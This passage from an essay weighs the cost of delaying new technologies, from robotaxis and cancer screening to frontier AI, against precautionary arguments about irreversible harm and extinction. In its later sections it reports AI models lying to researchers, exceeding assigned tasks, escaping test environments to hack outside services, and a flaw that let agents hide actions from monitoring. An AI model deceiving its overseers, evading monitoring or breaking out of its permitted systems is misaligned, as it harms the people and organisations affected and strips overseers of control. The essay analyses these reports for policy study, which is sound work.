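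Sunstein accepts precaution in some cases. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that regulators who face irreversible harm, and know little about its size or likelihood, should accept some burden to keep the option of preventing it later. Where catastrophe is possible, he would take special precautions against the worst case. He defends this in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) by arguing that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected loss from a true catastrophe, and that politicians put off precautions whose burdens are immediate and whose benefits come much later. He adds that some dangers have no known probability. Multiplying the probability of extinction by eight billion lives already accounts for the expected loss that people may fail to appreciate, but this can't be done when the probability is unknown.

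Kazman thought officials were too cautious because the public sees the victims of a bad drug but not the victims of delay. Sunstein's point about politicians is the reverse, because when a catastrophe may come decades later, or never, the visible losers are the people a precaution burdens today. The same wish to avoid blame could therefore make a government too slow both to approve drugs and to restrain something far more dangerous.

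### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve the principle for ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses everything can't place another bet. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local and limited harms.

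Their example is a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin, which sounds small enough to accept. But whoever accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. After n such risks, the chance of ruin is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

This comes to 1 per cent after 100 risks, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 99 per cent after about 46,000.

A high average return can hide a high risk of ruin. Suppose that a bet doubles a gambler's money nine times out of ten and otherwise takes all of it. Each bet multiplies the money by 1.8 on average, so if many gamblers make 20 bets each, they end up with an average of about 127,000 times their stake. But 88 per cent of them have nothing, and the average comes entirely from the 12 per cent who won every time and now hold about a million times their stake. A gambler who always follows the average will keep betting until he is broke, and humanity, like a single gambler,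 would have no one else's winnings to make up for its loss.

The argument applies most strongly to repeated risks, as in Häggström's warning about judging each AI release on its own. It is weaker against a single launch, because the total risk is then the risk of that launch, and under Bostrom's rule extinction already counts as the loss of all the years people have left.

Taleb and colleagues also claim that extinction does harm for all future time, so the harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But humanity won't last forever in any case, so the loss would be vast, though finite. That is why Bostrom could treat a percentage point of extinction risk as equivalent to ten million years of delay. An infinite loss would also make a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as bad as an even chance, so nobody could use the argument to choose between two plans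 that both carry some risk.

Their argument about uncertainty is better. Suppose a flood wall is five metres high and engineers expect the worst flood of the century to reach three metres, with a typical error of half a metre. If the errors follow a bell curve, the water has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of topping the wall. If the typical error is a whole metre, the chance is about 1 in 44, although the best estimate is still three metres. Someone who distrusts the forecasts should therefore build a higher wall. Likewise, whenever the best estimate is that a disaster won't happen, more doubt about that estimate raises the chance that it will.

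The argument then depends on which technologies carry a risk of ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops, because these spread and cross with wild plants, but not small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents stay local. Almost 90 per cent of American maize was genetically modified by 2014, but they argue that surviving a few rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make it safe, and that only a very long history is evidence against ruin. That is fair when people know how the disaster would happen, as they do with a loaded gun, but applying the same reasoning when nobody can describe how it would happen would keep almost any widespread new technology under suspicion for generations.

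Taleb and colleagues also reject the cost-of-delay argument for genetically modified crops such as golden rice, which contains a precursor of vitamin A and could help malnourished people. They reply that vitamins could be added to ordinary food instead, and that bad policy causes hunger anyway, since the United States burns over 40 per cent of its maize as fuel. They compare the appeal to famine with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. But as with safer roads, the alternatives help a malnourished child only if someone carries them out.

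### Ruin while standing still

Refusing a new technology can also lead to ruin. Suppose that pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers give humanity a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, which adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century. Suppose also that a new technology would carry a one-off 1 per cent risk of extinction but halve the yearly risk from other dangers. With the technology, the chance of extinction over the century falls to 5.8 per cent, so somebody who cared only about avoiding ruin should use it.

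Taleb and colleagues distrust this kind of remedy because interventions against one threat tend to create others, and they would rather remove the cause of the threat. They also note that life has survived three billion years of natural variation, and infer that the risks from nature itself must be very small. But governments can't eliminate natural pandemics the way they can dismantle weapons, and we can infer little from that survival about a world with nuclear arms and engineered viruses. Taleb and colleagues also say that the risk of extinction rises as the world becomes more connected.

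Even so, the background danger is a poor reason to hurry, because each year of waiting in the example adds only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of extinction. If a year of safety work cut the one-off risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, waiting would be safer. The case for waiting is weaker if the technology is already partly in use, as in Gan's model, where existing AI systems remain dangerous during a pause.

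### The value of being able to change course

Caution can also make sense for someone who has no special fear of catastrophe. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed this for irreversible projects, such as building on wild land. They argued that when better information is coming, people gain by keeping a choice they can still reverse. This gain is called option value, and Bostrom's safety tests have it too.

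Suppose that a government can introduce a technology now or in five years. There is an 80 per cent chance that the technology is safe and saves 10,000 lives in every five-year period. There is a 20 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw and causes 30,000 more deaths than it prevents in each period. Nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Over two periods, the expected number of lives saved is:

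going ahead now: 2 × (0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 30,000) = 4,000

never using it: 0

waiting, if research would reveal the flaw in the meantime: 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000

On present evidence, going ahead with the technology is better than giving it up, but waiting for the research is expected to save twice as many lives as going ahead now. Waiting saves an expected 2,000 fewer lives in the first period but avoids an expected 6,000 deaths in the second. Even if the research is imperfect, waiting is better as long as it has more than a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw if there is one.

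If the government could withdraw a flawed technology, it should go ahead at once, since it would save an expected 2,000 lives in the first period and 8,000 in the second. And if nothing new came to light during the five years, waiting would save only 2,000 lives. So the case for waiting needs both a decision that nobody can undo and information that arrives in time. (The deaths during the wait are as permanent as any others, and the sum counts them. What can be reversed is the policy of waiting.)

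Waiting can be the policy that saves the most lives on average and still look like a mistake most of the time. In four cases out of five, the technology will turn out to be safe, and the wait will have let 10,000 people die without preventing any harm. Critics will then say that hindsight proves the caution wrong, as Frazier and Thierer say of 2017.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may later prove harmful, and some of the industries using it couldn't then switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage, and speed up later.

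In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is harmful starts at 20 per cent. Any harm takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the industries using the technology couldn't give it up, and the damage would be one to five times the value of what each industry produces. The chance of a disaster still to come falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without trouble, and to about 3 per cent after 40. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new one into every industry when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 per cent.

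In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and a short delay takes little away from a fast-growing future. The result reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

These decades are a poor guide to how long patients should wait for a useful medical tool. In the example, the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so there is very little to lose by waiting. At the lower growth rate, under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no industry should adopt it for about 18 years, and even then it is only 11 per cent more productive. If it were twice as productive from the start, a quarter of industries should adopt it at once and the rest within about 23 years.

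Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or allowing it freely in industries where it can do little harm and barring it from riskier ones until a set date.

These arguments for precaution assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how little it uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. In his model, people can discover a harm only by using the technology, so a regulator who waits before allowing any use learns nothing. Discovery becomes more likely as more people use it.

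The two-period example can show the difference. Under Gans's assumption, the chance of discovering a flaw in the first period equals the share of people who use the technology. The table gives the expected lives saved over both periods.

| | Full use now | No use for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the flaw, and use can be undone | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Time reveals the flaw, but use can't be undone | 4,000 | 8,000 |
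| Only use reveals the flaw, and use can be undone | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Only use reveals the flaw, and use can't be undone | 4,000 | 2,000 |

Waiting is the better choice only where time reveals the flaw and use can't be undone. In the last row, a partial launch is better than either choice shown. Introducing the technology to two thirds of people first would save about 4,700 lives, because it would probably reveal a flaw while the other third were still not using the technology. More generally, Gans finds that when use can't be undone, the chance to learn makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and may persuade a pessimistic one to try the technology on a limited scale.

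In this example, if use can be reversed and is the only way to find out whether there is a flaw, the government should go ahead even if the chance of a flaw is as high as 40 per cent. If the chance is above 25 per cent, however, it should expect use in the first period to cause more deaths than it prevents. The first users would bear that risk to produce information that benefits everyone else, and they might not agree to do so.

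People learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. Gans points out that laboratory tests can show a technology's direct effects but not how people will change their behaviour in response, as when students lose motivation because AI can do their assignments. Frances Kelsey's delay of thalidomide gave the United States time to learn of the drug's harms, but only because people in other countries were already taking it.

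But learning from use requires a harm that people can notice and respond to. Gans writes mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and his argument applies to extinction only if smaller accidents come first. Without such warnings, the evidence from use arrives too late to help, as Taleb and colleagues say of ruin in general.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how fast to expand a technology that it can't later scale back. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains more from success or bears less of the harm. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have expanded the technology by each date and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets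 the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

They prove that no other rule in the model, including any tax, gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company wants or knows. A company that likes risk will stay below the limit only if its own information gives it reason to be careful, and society then benefits from its restraint. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the limit partway through. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar result for a cap that tightens or loosens as the regulator's beliefs change.

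Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how high the speed limit should be. The answer depends on whether people learn about a technology's dangers mainly by using it or through time and research, the assumption that divides Gans from Acemoglu and Lensman. A regulator who thinks people learn mainly through use has reason to set a higher limit. In all these models, the main effect of time is that people learn whether the technology is dangerous. If safety work also makes it less dangerous, as Bostrom and Gan assume, regulators have a further reason to wait, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit can account for this.

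An open letter in 2023 called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In hindsight, Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter was premature, since stronger systems had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. What people learned is a real argument against the pause, but the absence of harm is a weaker one, because precautions against an unlikely disaster usually turn out to have been unnecessary even when they were wise.

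### Stopping before the danger is visible

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of extinction from AI. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence long before anyone can see the danger. The halt would last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. People could go on using existing AI.

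The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Companies had already passed the 10²⁴ limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. The agreement would also restrict research into methods that get more ability out of the same computation.

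The limit is so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues think it far worse to set the limit too high than too low. They also expect a halt to become harder to enforce, because chips may spread and AI may speed up its own development until inspectors can no longer keep track. If that happens, governments that wait for clearer evidence may no longer be able to halt development.

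A hidden threshold also changes what people can infer from a good safety record. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous threshold lies in the next ten doublings of training scale, and that each doubling is equally likely to cross it. The first doubling then carries a 5 per cent risk. After five doublings without disaster, the chance that the ten doublings include a threshold has fallen from 50 to 33 per cent, but the risk of the next doubling has risen to 6.7 per cent. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster justify going faster. In this example, people can grow more confident that the technology is safe while each step becomes more dangerous.

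If dangerous abilities develop gradually and tests can detect them, though, developers could go further before stopping. Scher and colleagues cite current models that lie to users and cheat at their tasks as evidence that nobody knows how to control AI. The same incidents show that some faults appear while they are still harmless enough to study. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If they are right, the early faults would be a poor guide to the later ones.

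They admit that the agreement would mean forgoing beneficial AI, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they accept this because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. A 10 per cent chance amounts to about 820 million expected deaths, as many as occur from all causes in about 13 years. If superintelligence would have prevented every death from the start, a halt of more than about 13 years would cause more deaths among people now alive than it prevented, even if it removed the whole risk. If superintelligence would have prevented only a quarter of deaths, the halt could last about 53 years before that happened. A longer halt would be justified if the risk of extinction were higher or if future generations were also counted.

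Stopping early would also limit what researchers can learn. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system, and a limit below the scale of existing models would keep them far from that point. If he is right, the halt could last for decades without making the eventual launch much safer. The coalition could raise the limit when it noticed the lack of progress, but too late for people who had already died.

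## When the driving calculation carries over to AI

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both cite automated vehicles. Frazier and Thierer, in the Washington Examiner, treat the failed bills of 2017 as a warning against restraining AI. In IEEE Spectrum, Missy Cummings argues that driving software and chatbots rely on the same statistical guesswork, and that the companies that make them shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. But even if the two technologies work alike, a calculation of lives lost to delay that is sound for one may be worthless for the other.

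### Six conditions

A delay-cost figure can guide a decision if:

1. somebody has measured the harm that occurs now;
2. somebody has measured the new technology's performance in the same units;
3. the technology's worst failure has a known limit;
4. people can detect its failures and undo them;
5. the policy delays the very thing that would bring the benefit;
6. somebody can estimate how long the delay will last.

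Any error in the estimate of present harm directly affects the result. The estimate can be too high or too low, because death tolls rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the technology, but advocates tend to choose the broadest total, as when an essay defending American robotaxis counts road deaths worldwide.

Measuring performance in units other than lives usually makes the estimate too high, as when Kazman counted prevented ulcers as prevented deaths. Waymo's record has been an exception so far, because its cars avoid a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. Frontier AI has no comparable measure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest model beat Anthropic's best on a benchmark of multistep professional work, but nobody knows how to convert such a score into lives.

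A rare disaster can be missing from the record, which also makes the figure too high. Suppose that a technology saves 1,000 lives a year but carries a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that kills a million people. On average, the accident kills as many people as the technology saves. Yet there is a 99 per cent chance that after ten years the accident hasn't happened and the record shows 10,000 lives saved.

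Failures that nobody notices keep doing harm, and failures that nobody can undo do harm even after people discover them. But when people can find and correct faults quickly, early use also makes the technology safer. A calculation that ignores this improvement underestimates the cost of delay.

If the policy delays something other than the source of the benefit, the true cost of delay may be zero, however many people are dying. Assuming there is no cost can also be a mistake, because a rule aimed at the largest AI models might frighten investors away from medical ones.

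A policy can delay a technology for less time than it is in force, if other obstacles would have held the technology up anyway, or for much longer. Frazier and Thierer cite J. Storrs Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which argues that overregulation and lawsuits "clobbered the learning curve" of nuclear power and drove talented people out of engineering. If Hall is right, a few years of restriction can set an industry back by decades, and counting only the deaths in those few years greatly understates how many the delay causes.

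Most of these errors inflate the figure, and they compound because the formula multiplies its factors. If three factors are each double their true value, the result is eight times too high.

### How much damage one fault can do

Even with cars, the limit on the worst failure is a matter of degree, because a whole fleet shares its software. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars cover about 570,000 miles a day. Suppose that a faulty update caused one serious-injury crash every 10,000 miles. The number of crashes would depend on how quickly the company stopped the cars:

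after one hour: 570,000 ÷ 24 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 2

after one day: 570,000 ÷ 10,000 = 57

Waymo's cars prevent about 45 serious crashes a year at their present mileage, so one bad day would cancel more than a year's benefit. With a fleet a hundred times larger, the same day would cause 5,700 serious crashes. A company can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few cars first, and the damage is limited to what the cars on the road can do before somebody stops them.

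Such a limit is harder to set for AI agents, which can act on other people's computers. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei estimated in September that a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could recover from damage on that scale, unlike extinction. But no single company could switch off agents running on hijacked machines the way Waymo can stop its cars.

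Stopping agents in time also depends on seeing what they do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. But METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations haven't verified this.

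### Robotaxis and medical tools

The table applies the conditions to six decisions. It omits the measurement of present harm because official statistics cover road deaths and deaths from disease reasonably well.

| Decision | Performance in the same units | Worst failure limited | Failures found and undone | Policy delays the benefit | Length known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in a new city | For injuries | Largely | Usually | Yes | Yes |
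| A trial-tested medical tool | Partly | Yes | Slowly | If hospitals are ready | Yes |
| State audit and reporting duties | No | No | In part | Rarely | Roughly |
| OpenAI's pauses in 2026 | No | No | In part | Unclear | Yes |
| Amodei's extra year or two | No | No | In part | In part | Roughly |
| An indefinite worldwide halt | No | No | Unclear | If cures need stronger AI | No |

Suppose that a city makes Waymo wait a year, and that the company would have driven 10 million miles there, about a twentieth of its present yearly total. If human drivers there crash as often as in Phoenix (1.95 injury crashes per million miles) or Los Angeles (2.49), and Waymo's cars have 73 to 82 per cent fewer such crashes, the additional injury crashes are:

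low estimate: 10 × 1.95 × 0.73 ≈ 14

high estimate: 10 × 2.49 × 0.82 ≈ 20

The delay would also lead to about 0.1 deaths if the cars prevent 80 per cent of deaths, which is a working guess.

On these numbers, officials who first want two months of testing with safety drivers should expect two or three more injury crashes in the meantime. The testing is worthwhile if it is likely to prevent more injury crashes than that. Cummings gives a reason to test in each city: software that has learned to recognise one city's buses may misjudge different buses elsewhere, a problem engineers call drift.

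But the estimate is too high if Waymo has a limited number of cars and sends them to another city instead. The delay then affects where the injuries happen, and the national total hardly changes.

For AI-supported breast screening in Britain, the estimated effect of a year's delay ranged from roughly 140 lives lost to about 70 saved. A health service can't tell from this range whether the delay causes deaths, but it can see that any deaths are unlikely to number in the thousands. That is enough to compare the delay with other uses of the same money.

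The harm from a faulty update to the screening software also has a limit. At the rate in the Swedish trial, British screening would find about 1,000 cancers a month, so a month-long fault could hide no more than that, and a radiologist would still catch many of them. These faults are harder to detect than faults in driving software, because a crash is obvious at once, while a woman whose cancer the software misses may have no symptoms for two years. Hospitals can find them sooner by running each update on old mammograms whose outcomes they already know.

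Delaying regulatory approval may also have no effect on when patients benefit. If hospitals need another year to get ready for the software and can prepare before it is approved, approving it six months later would not delay its use.

### Audit and reporting duties

Frazier and Thierer fear that state laws will delay useful AI tools, but a reporting duty causes no delay if a company can fulfil it while its other work continues. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly creates duties of this kind. It requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Frazier and Thierer also complain that many of the pending bills cover conduct that is already illegal. Such bills may be pointless, but they can hardly delay a product that was already illegal.

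An audit delays a model's release if the company has to wait for the result. If five states each demanded a separate 30-day audit, one after another, the model would be five months late, compared with one month if they all accepted the same audit. This supports Frazier and Thierer's call for a national framework, but it doesn't support stopping the states from regulating development before Congress has written rules to replace theirs.

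Some safety duties also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the AI activity it covers. If a law required this everywhere and a company lost a fifth of its research computing, an 18-month development would finish between five and six weeks late in Gan's model, where research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the monitoring covers only part of the research. OpenAI also adopted the monitoring before any law required it, and requiring companies to do what they already do adds no delay.

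So a reasonable estimate of the delay is zero for most reporting duties and up to a month or two for the heaviest monitoring or an audit before release. Converting that delay into a number of deaths would first require a forecast of what the delayed models would do for patients.

### What the pauses of 2026 delayed

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026, and most of it has since resumed.

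| Pause | What stopped | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | 2 weeks | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Work resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | 17 to 47 days | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
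| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Anthropic plans to start in January |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It follows pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data.)

The length of a pause is easy to establish, but it isn't enough to produce a useful estimate of the deaths caused by the delay. If Amodei is right that AI will reduce cancer deaths by 95 per cent, and if a two-week pause makes every cure two weeks late, the formula gives about 350,000 deaths for OpenAI's summer pause. The number of cancer deaths and the length of the pause are both known. But nobody has tested the forecast, and the calculation assumes that OpenAI's training determines when the cures arrive and that no rival could deliver them sooner. The true figure could be close to zero, and no number between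 zero and 350,000 has better support.

OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of research jobs were still waiting in mid-August. But the pause applied to work inside the company, and customers kept the models they already had.

The shelved release affected customers more directly. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra sometime in October, so the wait for its replacement lasted between 17 and 47 days. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two related models, Sol and Luna, later that month, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Customers therefore missed only the difference between one version and the next. According to press reports, the shelved model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned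 tasks. OpenAI said more mildly, according to Bloomberg, that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Users would have had to check its work more closely, which would have taken up some of the time it saved them.

OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September shows that a short delay can reveal security flaws. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research systems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these before training resumed. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, so the search also helped people outside the company.

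Under the stopping rule, an 11-day delay benefits people now alive if it lowers a 20 per cent risk of extinction by even 0.02 percentage points. OpenAI may well have achieved that, but nobody can confirm it. Short pauses are also best suited to fixing security holes, because it is clear whether an attack succeeds. Establishing that a model would not try to escape would take much longer.

Anthropic's six-week wait will delay its next model by less than six weeks, because smaller research projects continue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security, that more than 100 other employees are following them, and that the company has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Customers may not notice the delay, since Amodei says in WPXI's report that American AI companies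 are rarely more than a few months apart. He says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

### An extra year or two

These pauses lasted weeks, whereas Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work. Companies could gain that time by slowing down. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If the company returned to its earlier pace, a year's progress at the current pace would take about two years.

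Whether that counts as a delay depends on the baseline. Every advance after the first year would be at least a year late compared with Anthropic's present pace, but none would be late compared with what somebody could have predicted from its pace in late 2025. The formula uses the present pace because it measures delay against what the technology could have done. By that standard, though, every acceleration also increases the calculated loss from going back to a speed that seemed fast a year ago.

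In the second essay, Amodei proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and slower frontier development. UA.News describes two of the limits. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve later ones, except for some safety work. For the first 14 days after training, it couldn't use any new model for research into stronger AI. Amodei compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

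Gan's model gives a rough estimate that the 18-month development would take about three and a half months longer if researchers always had to use the AI of 90 days earlier. That is well short of a year, although Amodei would let the regulator extend the waiting period substantially. The rule would do little harm to patients, because it restricts how AI companies use a new model in their own research and leaves hospitals free to use it.

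The full delay of a year or two could cause anywhere from almost no additional cancer deaths to more than 18 million, depending on whether Amodei's medical forecast is right. Someone who gives that forecast only a 10 per cent chance should expect about 900,000 deaths for each year of delay. That is too many to ignore, even though the estimate rests on a guess. But one percentage point of extinction risk equals about 82 million expected deaths, so a year of safety work would offset those 900,000 deaths if it lowered the risk by about 0.01 percentage points. Even if the forecast were certain to come true, the work would need to lower the risk by only 0.11 points.

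Most people who take the risk of extinction seriously would accept that a year of work could reduce it by such a small amount. But as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.01% would also see almost nothing to gain from reducing it. The calculation also counts a death from extinction the same as a death from cancer, though the average cancer patient has fewer years left to lose.

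Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and believes that careful companies can make the risk very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that only this belief could justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front while pulling rivals towards safer practices. He calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a delay of a year or two, used as Anthropic would use it, might lower the risk enough to outweigh the deaths the delay causes and still leave the risk much too high.

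### Halts without an end date

Nobody can estimate how long the worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues propose would last, so no total for the lives lost to the delay is defensible. Multiplying a yearly figure by 40 years instead of ten quadruples the total, so writers can get the total they want by choosing the length of the halt.

The delay from a narrower halt is easier to estimate because it would end when a rival caught up. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Any medicine that stronger AI brought would therefore arrive about six months or two years later.

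A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a flexible limit on how far an AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans. According to UA.News, companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate for each level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's level by its perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

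This limit has no end date either, but it should lead to fewer deaths than a halt below the level of today's models, because doctors and researchers could use any model up to the limit. The difference depends on whether the most valuable cures need an AI far beyond human ability. Perplexity doesn't help answer that question, because it measures neither danger nor medical value.

### Real-world results and speculative fears

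Frazier and Thierer write that "real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance." This is good advice for robotaxis in 2026, because they have real-world results. Applied to AI, the rule excludes predictions of human extinction, but also predictions of cures that nobody has found. It would also exclude their own prediction that more than 20 per cent of the cars sold in China by 2030 will be driverless.

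The rule would also count harms that have already occurred. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These break-ins are also results, although they can't be set against deaths in the same sum.

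Those who favour speed can answer that predictions of cures are less speculative than predictions of extinction, because medicine has made progress for more than a century and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes in his September essay that he survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated 50 years ago. Cures also arrive one disease at a time, so a forecast that is wrong about Alzheimer's can still be right about leukaemia.

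This is a good answer, and it supports a more careful estimate than the one based on a 95 per cent fall. About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year. Suppose frontier AI doubled the yearly fall in the cancer death rate, which is now about 2 per cent. If the faster progress began a year late, cancer deaths would be about 2 per cent higher in every later year than without the delay, or about 12,000 more deaths a year at first.

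The weak point is the assumption that frontier AI will help researchers find cures twice as fast, because past progress shows only that researchers find cures. Forecasting diseases separately also spreads the risk of error less than it seems to, since the forecasts for many diseases will fail together if AI turns out to be poor at choosing which biological process to attack.

The fact that humanity has never gone extinct isn't strong evidence of safety, since nobody would be left to record an extinction. A government that acted only on observed results could never take precautions against one. Governments don't follow that rule elsewhere. Scher and colleagues observe that the nuclear industry and other industries take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than the 10 per cent chance of extinction that they think many experts accept.

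Frazier and Thierer see nuclear power as an example of the benefits lost to caution. Strict rules can prevent accidents, but they can also keep coal plants open, and air pollution from coal kills people every year. Researchers can estimate those deaths, and even a terrible reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed, so a cost-of-delay estimate for nuclear power has a much firmer basis than one for superintelligence.

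A fairer approach would allow forecasts on both sides and ask what would count against them. People who expect AI to bring rapid cures could predict how many AI-designed drugs will succeed in late-stage trials by 2030, and people who want a pause could predict how much a year of safety work would reduce the rate at which agents break out of their test environments. Each result would test an assumption that is now a guess in the calculation, though neither would settle how likely extinction is.
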